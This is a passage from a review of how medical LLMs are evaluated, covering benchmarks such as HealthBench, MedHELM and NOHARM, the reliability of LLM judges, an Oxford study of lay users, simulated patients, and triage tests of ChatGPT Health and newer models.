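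The physicians' score of 43.7 on HealthBench Professional should also be interpreted carefully, because a doctor who gives a colleague a short, correct answer can lose points for what it leaves out. The MedHELM paper criticizes the original HealthBench for this, arguing that its rubrics reward exhaustive, cautious answers.

### MedHELM: a broad independent suite

MedHELM, developed at Stanford, covers more of what health services do. Its developers drafted a list of 98 tasks and expanded it to 121 after 29 clinicians reviewed it. The tasks range from suggesting diagnoses to assigning billing codes. The developers then assembled 37 benchmarks, 13 of them new, to cover the list. Where a task has a single right answer, software checks for it. Thirteen of the 37 benchmarks call for free text, which three LLM judges rate for accuracy, completeness and clarity.

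The paper ranks nine models by how often each beat another on the same benchmark. DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini ranked highest, each winning 66% of these comparisons. All nine date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer models have overtaken them, so the ranking is mostly out of date.

The pattern across tasks has changed less. MedHELM's nine models scored 0.76 to 0.89 out of 1 on communicating with patients, 0.63 to 0.77 on supporting clinical decisions and 0.53 to 0.63 on administration. In November 2026, *InclusionMed* also found administration to be the weakest area across 22 models, none of which scored above 25.3 out of 100 on it. These scores are lower than MedHELM's because *InclusionMed*'s administrative test gives no credit for a partly finished job.

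MedHELM also shows that general ability is a poor guide to medical ability. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked at the 86th percentile on general benchmarks but only the 44th on medical ones.

The main problem for patients is that benchmarks don't cover their needs well. None of the five benchmarks behind the InclusionMed ranking mainly tests how well models help patients and the public. Gemini 4 Argon leads that ranking with 49.1, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, both on 48.9, but patients can't use this order to choose a chatbot. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study that found too few patients' questions in standard benchmarks.

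### NOHARM: scoring potential harm

Most benchmarks reward good answers. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how badly a patient could suffer if a doctor simply followed the model's advice. An updated version includes models from 2026.

The benchmark's 100 cases come from real messages in which Stanford primary care doctors asked specialists for advice. Physicians changed details such as exact ages and lab values to protect the patients. For each case, the team listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take, 4,249 in all, and three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means the doctor should take the action, and leaving it out counts as a harm of omission. A rating of 3 or less means the doctor shouldn't take it, and recommending it counts as a harm of commission. The team called a harm severe only if all three raters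 did.

One case concerns a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. She wants to continue, and her next dose is due in two weeks. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling that dose, involving her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to reduce the reaction, advice that might have killed her.

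The share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across 20 LLMs and four medical tools that retrieve reference documents before answering. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing would risk severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was safer than no advice.

These percentages are more useful for comparing the safety of systems than for estimating how often patients will be harmed. Wu and colleagues say that their automated grader is strict and often marks an action as missing when the answer only implies it, though a doctor reading the answer might infer it. But the cases are questions from doctors and include clinical details that a patient might not know to mention, so the percentages could understate harm as well as overstate it.

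Even that ranking depends on the test. The four retrieval tools had the lowest rates of severe error in NOHARM, but Vishwanath and colleagues report in a 2026 *Nature Medicine* paper, which Wu and colleagues cite, that general-purpose models beat specialised clinical tools on medical benchmarks.

NOHARM also tests whether a model's advice gets worse when a case includes irrelevant details, as real patients' accounts often do. Specialists approved ten changes to each case, such as an extra item of medical history, that should not have affected the advice. Every model did worse on the altered cases, although the retrieval tools declined less than the general models.

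### Whether LLM judges can be trusted

HealthBench, MedHELM and NOHARM all depend on LLM judges, because physicians couldn't grade every answer from every new model. The usual check is to compare the judge's grades with physicians' grades on a sample of answers.

Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of their yes-or-no decisions and found that they split in 22.5% of cases. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

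That is partly reassuring for comparing averages, because random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of answers. But if the judge and the physicians both favour confident, well-organised prose, a larger test will produce more precise scores with the same bias.

Differences in how strictly physicians graded explained little of the variation in grades, and the particular case explained much more. Physicians disagreed most about whether the model had asked for the right context (30.0% of cases), followed by emergency referrals (25.8%). Both matter a lot to someone using a chatbot at home. Missing information or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. Test designers could therefore get more consistent grades by writing more detailed cases, but those cases would look less like the messages patients send.

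MedHELM's evidence for its judges is weaker. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, its three judges' agreement with clinicians was 0.47, slightly higher than the clinicians' average agreement with each other (0.43). But the comparison covered 56 answers, and an older program that only measures how closely an answer resembles a reference text scored 0.44.

*No-Harm-Jury* cites a study that found almost no agreement between different LLMs on absolute scores. Clearer instructions may not solve the problem, because *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying the rubrics made LLM judges agree more with each other but not with humans. Agreement between LLM judges is therefore not enough to show that they agree with people.

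NOHARM's judge has the best record. On 1,410 decisions, its agreement with physicians was 0.804, slightly higher than the physicians' 0.784 with each other. It probably does better than other judges because it only has to identify whether an answer recommends a particular action. Specialists have already decided whether that action is good. Wu and colleagues also checked whether judges favour models from their own maker. Claude and Gemini judges still rated OpenAI's models highest, so self-preference doesn't explain that ranking.

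### What a high score can support

A model can score well because it saw the test during training, even if nobody intended that. MedQA has been public for years and HealthBench is public too, so developers can't easily rule this out. Wu and colleagues published 30% of their cases and kept the rest private. To see how cheating would affect scores, they gave one model the public cases along with the experts' recommendations and trained another on them. Both did almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the other models in the study showed that gap.

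Private benchmarks are harder for outside researchers to use, however. Fourteen of MedHELM's 37 benchmarks are private, so outside researchers have to send their models to the developers for testing. Of the 388 medical benchmarks that the InclusionMed Collaboration collected, only 104 came with enough material for others to rerun them directly.

Private test cases also don't stop a developer from training for the style of the test. If physicians teach a model to give the kind of answer that earns points on a rubric, its score on new rubrics will rise. Patients benefit if the rubrics reward what they need, but may just get longer answers if the rubrics mostly reward thoroughness.

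A systematic review by Bedi and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in 2025, found that only 5% of evaluations used real patient data. According to the MedHELM paper, the same review found that 64% of evaluations concentrated on licensing exams and diagnostic tasks. Real records contain contradictions, abbreviations and old information that a tidy vignette leaves out. Some newer tests use health records, including NOHARM and 12 of the 13 benchmarks created for MedHELM. But they come from few places. Among the InclusionMed tasks with an identifiable country, 94% were set in the United States.

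The evidence is firmer where researchers can compare a model's output with what later happened to the patient. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026), which summarises a review of the field, describes mixed results for diagnostic reasoning and more consistent ones for prediction. In one hospital study, a model using wearable-sensor readings identified deteriorating patients 8 to 24 hours earlier than standard alerts did. Researchers could check those warnings against what happened to the patients, but they can't check answers to HealthBench conversations this way because the conversations have no recorded outcomes.

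Most benchmarks also stop after one reply. Some HealthBench conversations contain several messages, but the earlier ones are fixed and the model writes only the last. If it asks the woman with the sore calf whether she has travelled recently, it may earn points for the question, but she never answers. Wu and colleagues added missing details to their cases so that a single reply would be enough. Only 79 of the 388 benchmarks in the InclusionMed collection involve several rounds. A model can therefore score well without showing that it can get the necessary facts from a worried person who doesn't know which ones matter. This may be one reason benchmark scores have failed to predict how well lay users do with the same models.

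## Conversations between lay users and models

A patient has to describe her problem in her own words, make sense of the reply and decide what to do. Even when a model is capable of giving the right answer, she can still end up without the help she needs because her description is incomplete or she misunderstands the reply. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from a randomised experiment at the University of Oxford.

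### The Oxford experiment

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024 and gave each up to two of ten vignettes. Participants had to respond as if they were at home with the symptoms. The University of Oxford (2026) describes two of the cases: a young man gets a severe headache after a night out with friends, and a new mother is constantly exhausted and out of breath. The conditions behind the ten vignettes ranged from a cold and hay fever to a brain bleed and a clot in the lungs. Each vignette also included irrelevant details of lifestyle and past illness, so participants had to work out what was relevant.

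Three doctors revised the vignettes until they all agreed on the right disposition for each: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, accident and emergency, or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that could explain each case. The researchers merged the four lists and counted a participant's answer as correct if it named at least one condition on the merged list.

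Participants in three of the four groups had to consult an LLM, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the web before it answers). The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the NHS's. Each group produced 600 answers.

The researchers also gave the vignettes directly to the models, which named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right disposition in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right disposition in fewer than 44.2%.

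The people with LLMs chose the right disposition about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher, which implies that it named one in a little under half of cases. It was also more likely to name the serious conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

Disposition, the choice of what level of care to seek, matters more for safety, but the models were less accurate at it. Even alone, they were wrong more than 40% of the time. Other studies suggest that this is common. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, reviewed 19 studies and found that LLMs alone chose the right level of care in 57.8 to 76.0% of cases, compared with 47.3 to 62.4% for lay people without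 help. A person who followed such a model perfectly would gain something, but much less than its exam scores suggest.

### Where the right answer got lost

To find out where things went wrong, Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for every condition the models had mentioned.

| Source of help | Model alone names a relevant condition | Model mentions one in conversation | Relevant conditions per final answer (95% interval) |
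|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
| Usual sources (control) | | | 0.55–0.67 |

Command R+ performed worst on its own and best in conversations with users, although the margins of error for the conversation results overlap. Its users still listed the fewest relevant conditions.

The models mentioned a relevant condition about 26 percentage points less often when a person described the case than when the models received the vignette directly. The rest of the loss occurred after the model replied. Fewer than 34.5% of final answers named a relevant condition, so at most about half of the people who had been shown one included it in their answer.

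If the woman with the sore calf doesn't mention her flight, the model may never suggest a clot. Even if it lists a clot among the possible causes, she may decide that she has pulled a muscle.

Participants were poor at choosing among the conditions the models suggested. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

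Part of this loss may come from the scoring. Participants lost no points for listing wrong conditions, so one who copied everything the model suggested would have scored about twice as well as the actual participants did. Some people may not have bothered to write more. But the control group answered the same question under the same rules and still did better, and short answers can't explain the poor choices of disposition.

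The researchers also read 30 conversations in full, one for each pairing of model and vignette. In 16 of them, the opening message gave only part of the information the model needed. Seven of those 16 people added symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. Several participants mostly asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest anything else.

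The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer at first, then added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. Two others focused on a single term in the message that wasn't central to the problem, "pre-eclampsia" in one case and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. One model recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency line, although all the participants lived in the UK.

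In the most alarming example, two people described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar messages. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues treat this as a sign that small changes in wording can change a model's advice. If both messages came from the sample of 30 conversations, which had only one per model for each vignette, then two different models answered them, and the conflicting advice may also reflect differences between the models. Either way, neither person could have known from the reply alone whether to trust it.

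People also judged the replies in ways that had little to do with medicine. One participant justified a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another held back some information and used it later to test the model's suggestions. This is a clever check, but it deprives the model of facts it might need. Some participants did notice a mistake and steer the conversation away from it.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

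Before a release, developers could in principle predict these failures from cheaper tests. Bean and colleagues tried two.

The researchers first took 236 questions from the licensing-exam benchmark MedQA that mentioned conditions on the doctors' lists. They compared each model's score on the questions about a condition with the scores of people who had used that model on the matching vignette, both for identifying conditions and for choosing dispositions. The model's exam score was higher in 56 of 60 comparisons. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while the people using it scored below 20%.

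It is unsurprising that a multiple-choice test is easier. More importantly, the exam scores were largely uncorrelated with people's results, so they didn't help identify the conditions on which people would struggle. The evidence for this is somewhat limited, though, because only 6 of the questions concerned tinnitus and 10 the brain bleed, which is too few to reveal a modest correlation.

The other test replaced the participants with patients simulated by GPT-4o. The researchers gave it each vignette and told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use plain language, keep its messages short and not invent symptoms. It then consulted each of the three models ten times per vignette. The simulated patients chose the right disposition in 57.3% of the 300 conversations and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, far more often than the real participants had.

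The simulation mostly didn't show which cases were hard, information that a developer could have used to correct for the inflated average. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one vignette than on another, real people scored only 2 to 3 points higher for dispositions and no higher for conditions. The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 pairings of model and vignette, all ten chose the right disposition or all ten chose a wrong one.

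A likely reason is that GPT-4o retains its medical knowledge when told to act as a layperson. With the whole vignette in its prompt, it can identify the details a doctor would want, and it includes them in its messages. Real patients may leave such details out because they don't see the relevance.

Simulated users have similar faults outside medicine. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 LLM simulators with 451 people on 165 non-medical tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, wrote in too uniform a style and showed little of the frustration or vagueness of real users, so assistants succeeded more often with the simulators than with people.

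More recently, researchers have tried to make the simulated users write less tidily. *MTDiag* (2026), a set of diagnostic conversations, uses a simulator trained on real users' chats with ChatGPT, so that its patients' messages are colloquial, incomplete and hesitant. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) offers a better way to check such simulators, which is to compare whole sets of conversations. Reviewers usually judge simulated conversations one at a time, but each can look realistic while the set lacks the variety of real ones. The paper uses about 1,000 real conversations from 16 kinds of chatbot use for its comparison, and finds that simulators still miss some behaviour specific to each kind.

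Making simulated users' messages vaguer should help reproduce how real people leave out information, but it does not reproduce how they misread or ignore the advice they receive. A medical simulator would need to match real people in both respects before a developer could rely on it, and checking that requires an experiment much like the Oxford one.

### Whether the result still holds

An obvious objection to the study is that the models it tested, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all date from 2024. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) quoted an OpenAI spokesperson's response that ChatGPT's current models are significantly better at health questions than the one in the study, which the company has phased out.

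That is surely right about the models' answers. But better medical knowledge can't do much to improve the naming of conditions, because the old models already got that right about 95% of the time when they had the facts. To improve it, newer models would have to get more information from users or put their advice in a form that people follow. The OpenAI and InclusionMed results are mixed on how well current models ask for missing facts. The old models were often wrong about disposition, however, even with all the facts, so a model with better judgement could help people there without any change in how they use it.

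No one seems to have published a repeat of the Oxford study with models from 2025 or 2026, so the current size of the gap is unknown. Bean and colleagues think stronger models might help real users more, or might only widen the gap between how well a model performs alone and how well people do with its help.

A second weakness is that the participants weren't ill. They were paid £2.25 to read about someone else's symptoms and relay them. A woman with a swollen leg can look at it again when the model asks if it is red, and she has far more reason to answer correctly, so the study may exaggerate the problem. But she may also be frightened or in pain, and she has no written description containing the relevant facts. Real conversations show the same kind of omission. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of a large collection of real health chats with LLMs, concludes that users may unintentionally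 leave out context and get misleading replies as a result.

The objection that the study used few vignettes is harder to answer. With 600 answers per group, the averages for these ten cases are fairly precise, but ten other cases could produce quite different averages. The researchers chose common conditions that people may recognise, and the results might not hold for rare ones. The control group also had access to the NHS website, which is free, well known and written for this purpose. The same LLMs might compare better in a country without an equivalent site.

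A model's own score still does not show how well its users will do. The study is good evidence that the two can differ widely, but weaker evidence of how much they differ for someone using ChatGPT this month.

### Models that ask first

Doctors ask questions because they don't expect patients to know which facts matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a study of 80 new outpatients in which the doctor's diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of them. The paper uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between what a patient first says and the organised case that a benchmark supplies.

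General chatbots have mostly left users to supply any missing information themselves. In one test of 2025 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked no questions in 90% of its first replies to people's health questions.

The largest trial of a remedy is Google's *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026). Between June 2025 and April 2026, the researchers invited Fitbit users in the US to discuss their own symptoms with a Gemini-based system, and 13,917 completed at least one conversation. Participants were randomly assigned to one of five versions. In one, the user led the conversation, as in an ordinary chatbot. Two versions asked the standard questions of a medical history, such as when the symptom started and what makes it worse, one with fixed wording and the other with flexible wording. In the last two, the model chose its own questions. Google's AMIE, a separate system for interviewing patients,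 relies on the same idea.

Every version ended with a list of possible diagnoses. The researchers checked these lists against diagnoses that 1,228 participants said they had received from a clinician. The reported diagnosis was among the model's top five in 77.5% of cases when the model asked the standard questions and 72.1% when it chose its own, a difference that could be due to chance. On average, the interviews were 27.6% more accurate than the user-led chats. The user-led chats were therefore accurate in roughly 47% or 59% of cases, depending on whether 27.6% means percentage points or a relative increase. In either case, changing only the model's instructions produced a large gain.

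The trial also addresses two criticisms of the Oxford study, because participants in this trial had real symptoms and the cases covered hundreds of conditions. When the team repeated the exercise with 1,509 people from a general US survey panel, accuracy was 72.6%, slightly lower than the 77.7% among the Fitbit users.

The SymptomAI trial assessed the model's list of diagnoses but not what users concluded from it. In the Oxford study, the larger drop in accuracy came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition, and a SymptomAI user who read five possible diagnoses also had to choose among them. The researchers also did not test whether people went to the right place for care. The user-led version ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is newer than the Oxford models but well behind current ones. About 40,000 people enrolled, and most never finished a conversation. If the longer interviews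 put off more of the impatient users, who may also describe their symptoms less fully, the results would overstate how well the interviews work.

Breda and colleagues also report that physicians who read the same conversations produced less accurate lists than the model did. However, the physicians couldn't ask questions, and much of their usefulness comes from asking them.

*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found that people mostly didn't resent the time it took to answer a model's questions. The paper's system, Google's Wayfinding AI, is a version of Gemini trained to ask for context. In an early round of interviews, eight of ten people preferred a prototype that asked questions for four turns before answering over one that answered straight away.

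In the next round, participants used a prototype that gave long answers with questions embedded in them, and only one of ten directly answered any of the questions. Others hadn't noticed them or took them as rhetorical. One man described them as "questions for me to ask myself". The team then trained the model to format its questions consistently and moved its provisional answer to a separate column, leaving only the questions in the main chat.

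In the final test, 130 people took their own health questions to both Wayfinding AI and ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, without knowing which was which. About 88% of Wayfinding AI's first replies included a specific clarifying question, compared with 8% of ordinary Gemini's. Conversations about symptoms averaged 5.0 turns with Wayfinding AI and 3.3 with ordinary Gemini, and users spent more of the Wayfinding AI conversations supplying details. They rated Wayfinding AI as more helpful and better suited to their situation, but showed no clear preference when asked which they would choose next time.

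Sayres and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, and their final test can't separate the effect of the model from that of the screen layout because they changed both together. They also cite a study in which instructing LLMs to ask clarifying questions made the LLMs perform worse. SymptomAI's interviews also relied on instructions, so this approach can work, but its success apparently depends on the instructions and the questions.

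### Advice that people can act on

Even a perfect interview solves only part of the problem. In a German trial reported in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 600 lay people one of 27 vignettes each, all based on descriptions that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care, then saw advice on the case from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app that asks structured questions, and chose again. The researchers had entered the symptoms themselves, so no information was lost at that step and participants only had to read the result.

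Ada's advice raised the share of correct choices from 53.2% to 64.5%, while ChatGPT's barely changed it (54.8% before, 54.2% after). Most of the difference came from cases that people could safely treat at home. Ada's advice raised the share of participants who recognised these cases from 13.1% to 36.9%, while ChatGPT's lowered it from 16.3% to 8.1%.

The trial took place in March 2024, so the version of ChatGPT it tested is as dated as the Oxford models. It also tested only one app, a well-regarded one, and the review of 19 studies found that the accuracy of apps of this kind ranges from 11.5% to 90.0%. Still, the app, which was not an LLM, is a rare example of a tool that measurably improved lay people's decisions.

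Interviews with 24 other people, who used the tools themselves, suggest some reasons. One complained that ChatGPT began with a generic recommendation to see a doctor, although the participant had already described the symptoms. Several liked Ada's estimates of how many people in ten or a hundred with such symptoms have each condition, and missed them in ChatGPT. When an answer listed too many possibilities or contradicted what participants already believed, they tended to give up and decide to see a doctor quickly, which is usually safe but defeats much of the purpose of using the tool.

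*CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for patient-facing triage, focuses on answers that mix several kinds of advice. In its example, a user writes only that they feel dizzy, and the model replies with self-care tips and emergency warnings, then puts its questions at the end. The reply may be medically sound, but the useful next step is for the user to answer the questions, and a dizzy person may not read that far. *CARE-Bench* recommends making one action clear at a time, in this case by asking a few targeted questions with a brief safety warning.

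Many people use chatbots to help with that kind of decision. *CARE-Bench* cites a 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF, in which 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. It is still unknown whether the one-action format leads them to better decisions.

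Developers can't judge the quality of a model's medical answers by asking users which ones they like. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten lay people gave similar ratings to answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, while five physicians saw clear differences in accuracy, completeness and how well the answers conveyed urgency. The ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete were harder for lay people to understand. Both groups were very small, and the lay people were young, with an average age of about 25. But if the pattern holds more widely, rubrics that reward completeness could make a model's advice harder for patients to use.

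## Triage advice: recognising an emergency

Lay users often choose the wrong level of care even after talking to a model, but sometimes the model's own advice is wrong. The best-known evidence is a test in which ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than was needed in 52% of emergencies. The figure is accurate, but it comes from only two medical conditions, and similar tests give very different rates depending on the cases and on how the model has to answer.

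### Two kinds of mistake

A chatbot could avoid under-triage by sending everyone to hospital, or avoid over-triage by sending no one. Any useful threshold lies between these extremes and produces some mistakes of both kinds.

Nearly all the harm from under-triage falls on the patient, and it can be permanent. Over-triage affects more people, because the patient loses an evening and may face a large bill while others wait longer. *CARE-Bench* cites research linking crowded emergency departments to delayed care and worse outcomes. After false alarms, people may also learn to ignore the next warning, as clinicians do when their software alerts them too often.

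Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, express the trade-off between missed emergencies and unnecessary hospital trips as a ratio of harms. Let p be the chance that the patient has an emergency, M the harm of missing it and U the harm of an unnecessary trip. Staying at home has an expected harm of p × M, and going to hospital has an expected harm of (1 − p) × U. Going is the better choice when p is higher than U / (U + M). If missing an emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary trip, this threshold is 1 in 11, or about 9%. If the two are equally bad, it is 50%.

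Suppose two doctors agree that the woman with the sore calf has a 20% chance of needing emergency care. The one who uses the ten-to-one ratio will send her to hospital, but the one who weighs the two mistakes equally won't. Yamin and colleagues point out that different ratios could be reasonable for a crowded city hospital, a remote clinic and an anxious parent at midnight. A chatbot also applies some ratio whenever it gives advice, but usually nobody has chosen it openly.

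### The Mount Sinai test

Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health from 9 to 11 January 2026, within days of its launch. For their paper, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), they wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions each, making 60 vignettes. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and lab results.

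The team then made 16 variants of each vignette by changing the patient's race and gender, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance. This produced 960 messages, each sent in a new conversation.

Every message to ChatGPT Health included instructions to reply with a short explanation, a confidence score and exactly one of four letters: A for staying at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now. The instructions also limited it to the information provided and required it to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions.

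Three physicians set the correct answers from clinical guidelines. For half of the vignettes, the borderline cases, they accepted either of two neighbouring letters. For example, they accepted C or D for a swollen calf after a long journey. Advice to see a doctor within two days would therefore have counted as correct for the woman with the sore calf, even though a same-day assessment is safer.

For the other half, only one letter was right:

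| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| B: doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| C: doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| D: emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

The confidence scores were little help in spotting mistakes. They averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and even that small difference seems to reflect which cases were easier.

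### Two conditions behind the 52%

The 52% figure represents 33 of 64 responses, and the 64 covered only two conditions. ChatGPT Health missed 28 of 32 asthma emergencies and 5 of 32 cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. In all 33 missed cases, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

The asthma patient was a 36-year-old who had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the version with test results, the carbon dioxide in the blood was slightly raised, which is a warning sign because someone breathing fast during an attack should be clearing more of it than usual. ChatGPT Health mentioned the raised level in its explanation but described the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

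The ketoacidosis patient was a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes. ChatGPT Health missed this emergency only in the version that included lab results. In that version, it correctly named early or mild ketoacidosis but then cited the normal potassium and kidney results as reassuring. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that it confused ketoacidosis, which is always an emergency, with ordinary high blood sugar.

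One of the journal's reviewers objected that four emergency vignettes were too few for such a prominent claim. So on 27 January the team tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health told the patient to go to the emergency department in all 128 responses. However, OpenAI may have updated the model since the main test.

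Pooling all six conditions gives 33 misses in 192 responses, or 17%. Neither 17% nor 52% is a general miss rate, because both depend on the mix of conditions the researchers chose. If textbook cases made up 90% of emergencies, the same results would imply a miss rate of about 5%.

Another reviewer argued that the test gave emergencies too much weight, since people in an emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than to consult ChatGPT. The reviewer is probably right about strokes and anaphylaxis, but the same reasoning suggests that the emergencies people do take to a chatbot are disproportionately those that don't look like emergencies yet. The asthma result is more relevant to those cases than the perfect score on textbook cases.

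The number of responses also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the 16 variants of each vignette share most of their text and changing the details usually had little effect on the answers. The study is good evidence that ChatGPT Health handled one kind of asthma attack badly in January 2026, but weak evidence about how it handles emergencies in general.

### Home-care cases and reassurance from friends

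ChatGPT Health over-triaged 65% of the cases that people could safely manage at home. The rate was 34% with test results and 95% without them. The higher figure is probably closer to ordinary use, because most people asking from home have no test results. But these figures come from only four scenarios, including a viral sore throat and blood in the urine after exercise.

Over-triage here includes advice to see a doctor in the next few weeks. Yamin and colleagues calculate that ChatGPT Health sent only about 10% of the non-emergency cases in their analysis (roughly 50 responses) to the emergency department. At least 30 of the 83 over-triaged responses to home-care cases must therefore have recommended something less urgent, such as an appointment.

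In borderline cases, ChatGPT Health's advice differed from its advice on the unaltered vignette in 13.3% of responses when a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and in 3.3% without such a comment. According to the paper's abstract, most of the shifts were towards less urgent care, but the count was 21 of 40, just over half. Only 3 of the 480 borderline responses recommended less urgent care than the physicians considered safe.

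Race, gender and barriers to care had no statistically significant effect, but the study had too few misses to rule out a substantial difference, particularly for Black patients.

### The suicide-crisis banner

ChatGPT Health can show a "Help is available" banner with a link to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, a US helpline. The banner is separate from the model's written answer. In one vignette about suicidal thoughts, it appeared in all 16 variants without lab results and in none of the 16 that included normal lab results, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide.

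The team then tested seven such scenarios, again with and without test results. According to the supplement to Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper, the banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses, all from 4 of the 14 vignettes.

Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) quotes the senior author, Girish Nadkarni, as calling the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". The evidence that they were inverted is weaker than the evidence that they were erratic. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses across the three scenarios in which the patient had thought of a method, and in 23 of 96 across the three with active suicidal thoughts but no method. Within each group, all the banners came from a single scenario. Whether or not the alerts were inverted, a safeguard that disappears when someone adds a normal blood test result is unreliable.

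### The same cases in four formats

The requirement to choose a letter was the most contested part of the design. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the basic variant of each of the 60 vignettes in four formats. The first was the original message. The second kept the original wording but removed the instructions about how to answer, so the model replied in free text. The other two presented the same facts as a patient might type them, with one asking for free text and the other for a single letter.

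The table shows how many responses to the four original emergency vignettes advised going to the emergency department. Two LLM judges converted the free-text answers into letters, and the table gives both counts where they disagreed.

| Vignette | Original message | Original wording, free text | Patient wording, free text | Patient wording, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
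| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 1 or 5 of 6 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with test results | 12 of 12 | 5 or 6 of 6 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Under-triage rate | 17% | 35% | 50% | 21% |

ChatGPT Health's 52% covers all 16 variants, while Fraile Navarro and colleagues used only one, so comparing it with their 17% doesn't show that newer models are three times as safe. On that one variant, ChatGPT Health missed one of the four emergencies, or 25%. With so few cases, the difference between 25% and 17% is very weak evidence that newer models are safer.

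Free-text answers scored worse largely because the four-letter scale has no option between C and D. The models typically told the patient with asthma symptoms to go to an urgent care clinic or emergency department within hours. The judges scored this advice as C, the same letter as an appointment in two days. All the free-text answers to patient-style messages that counted as under-triage were of this kind.

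Many of the answers were also conditional. For the ketoacidosis case without test results, the models usually said that it looked like ketoacidosis and told the patient to check their glucose and ketones, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. The judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore such conditions. By a keyword count, 60% of all free-text answers to patient-style messages advised more urgent care depending on something the model didn't know, and 37% asked the patient a question.

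This is sensible advice for a first reply, and a physician who reviewed two of the answers to these emergency cases rated both as safe. But it leaves the final step to the patient, and someone who reads "get seen today" but skips the part about ketones could wait for an evening appointment when they should be in hospital. The 50% figure probably makes the models' advice look worse than it was, but requiring them to answer with a letter hides how much the patient still has to do.

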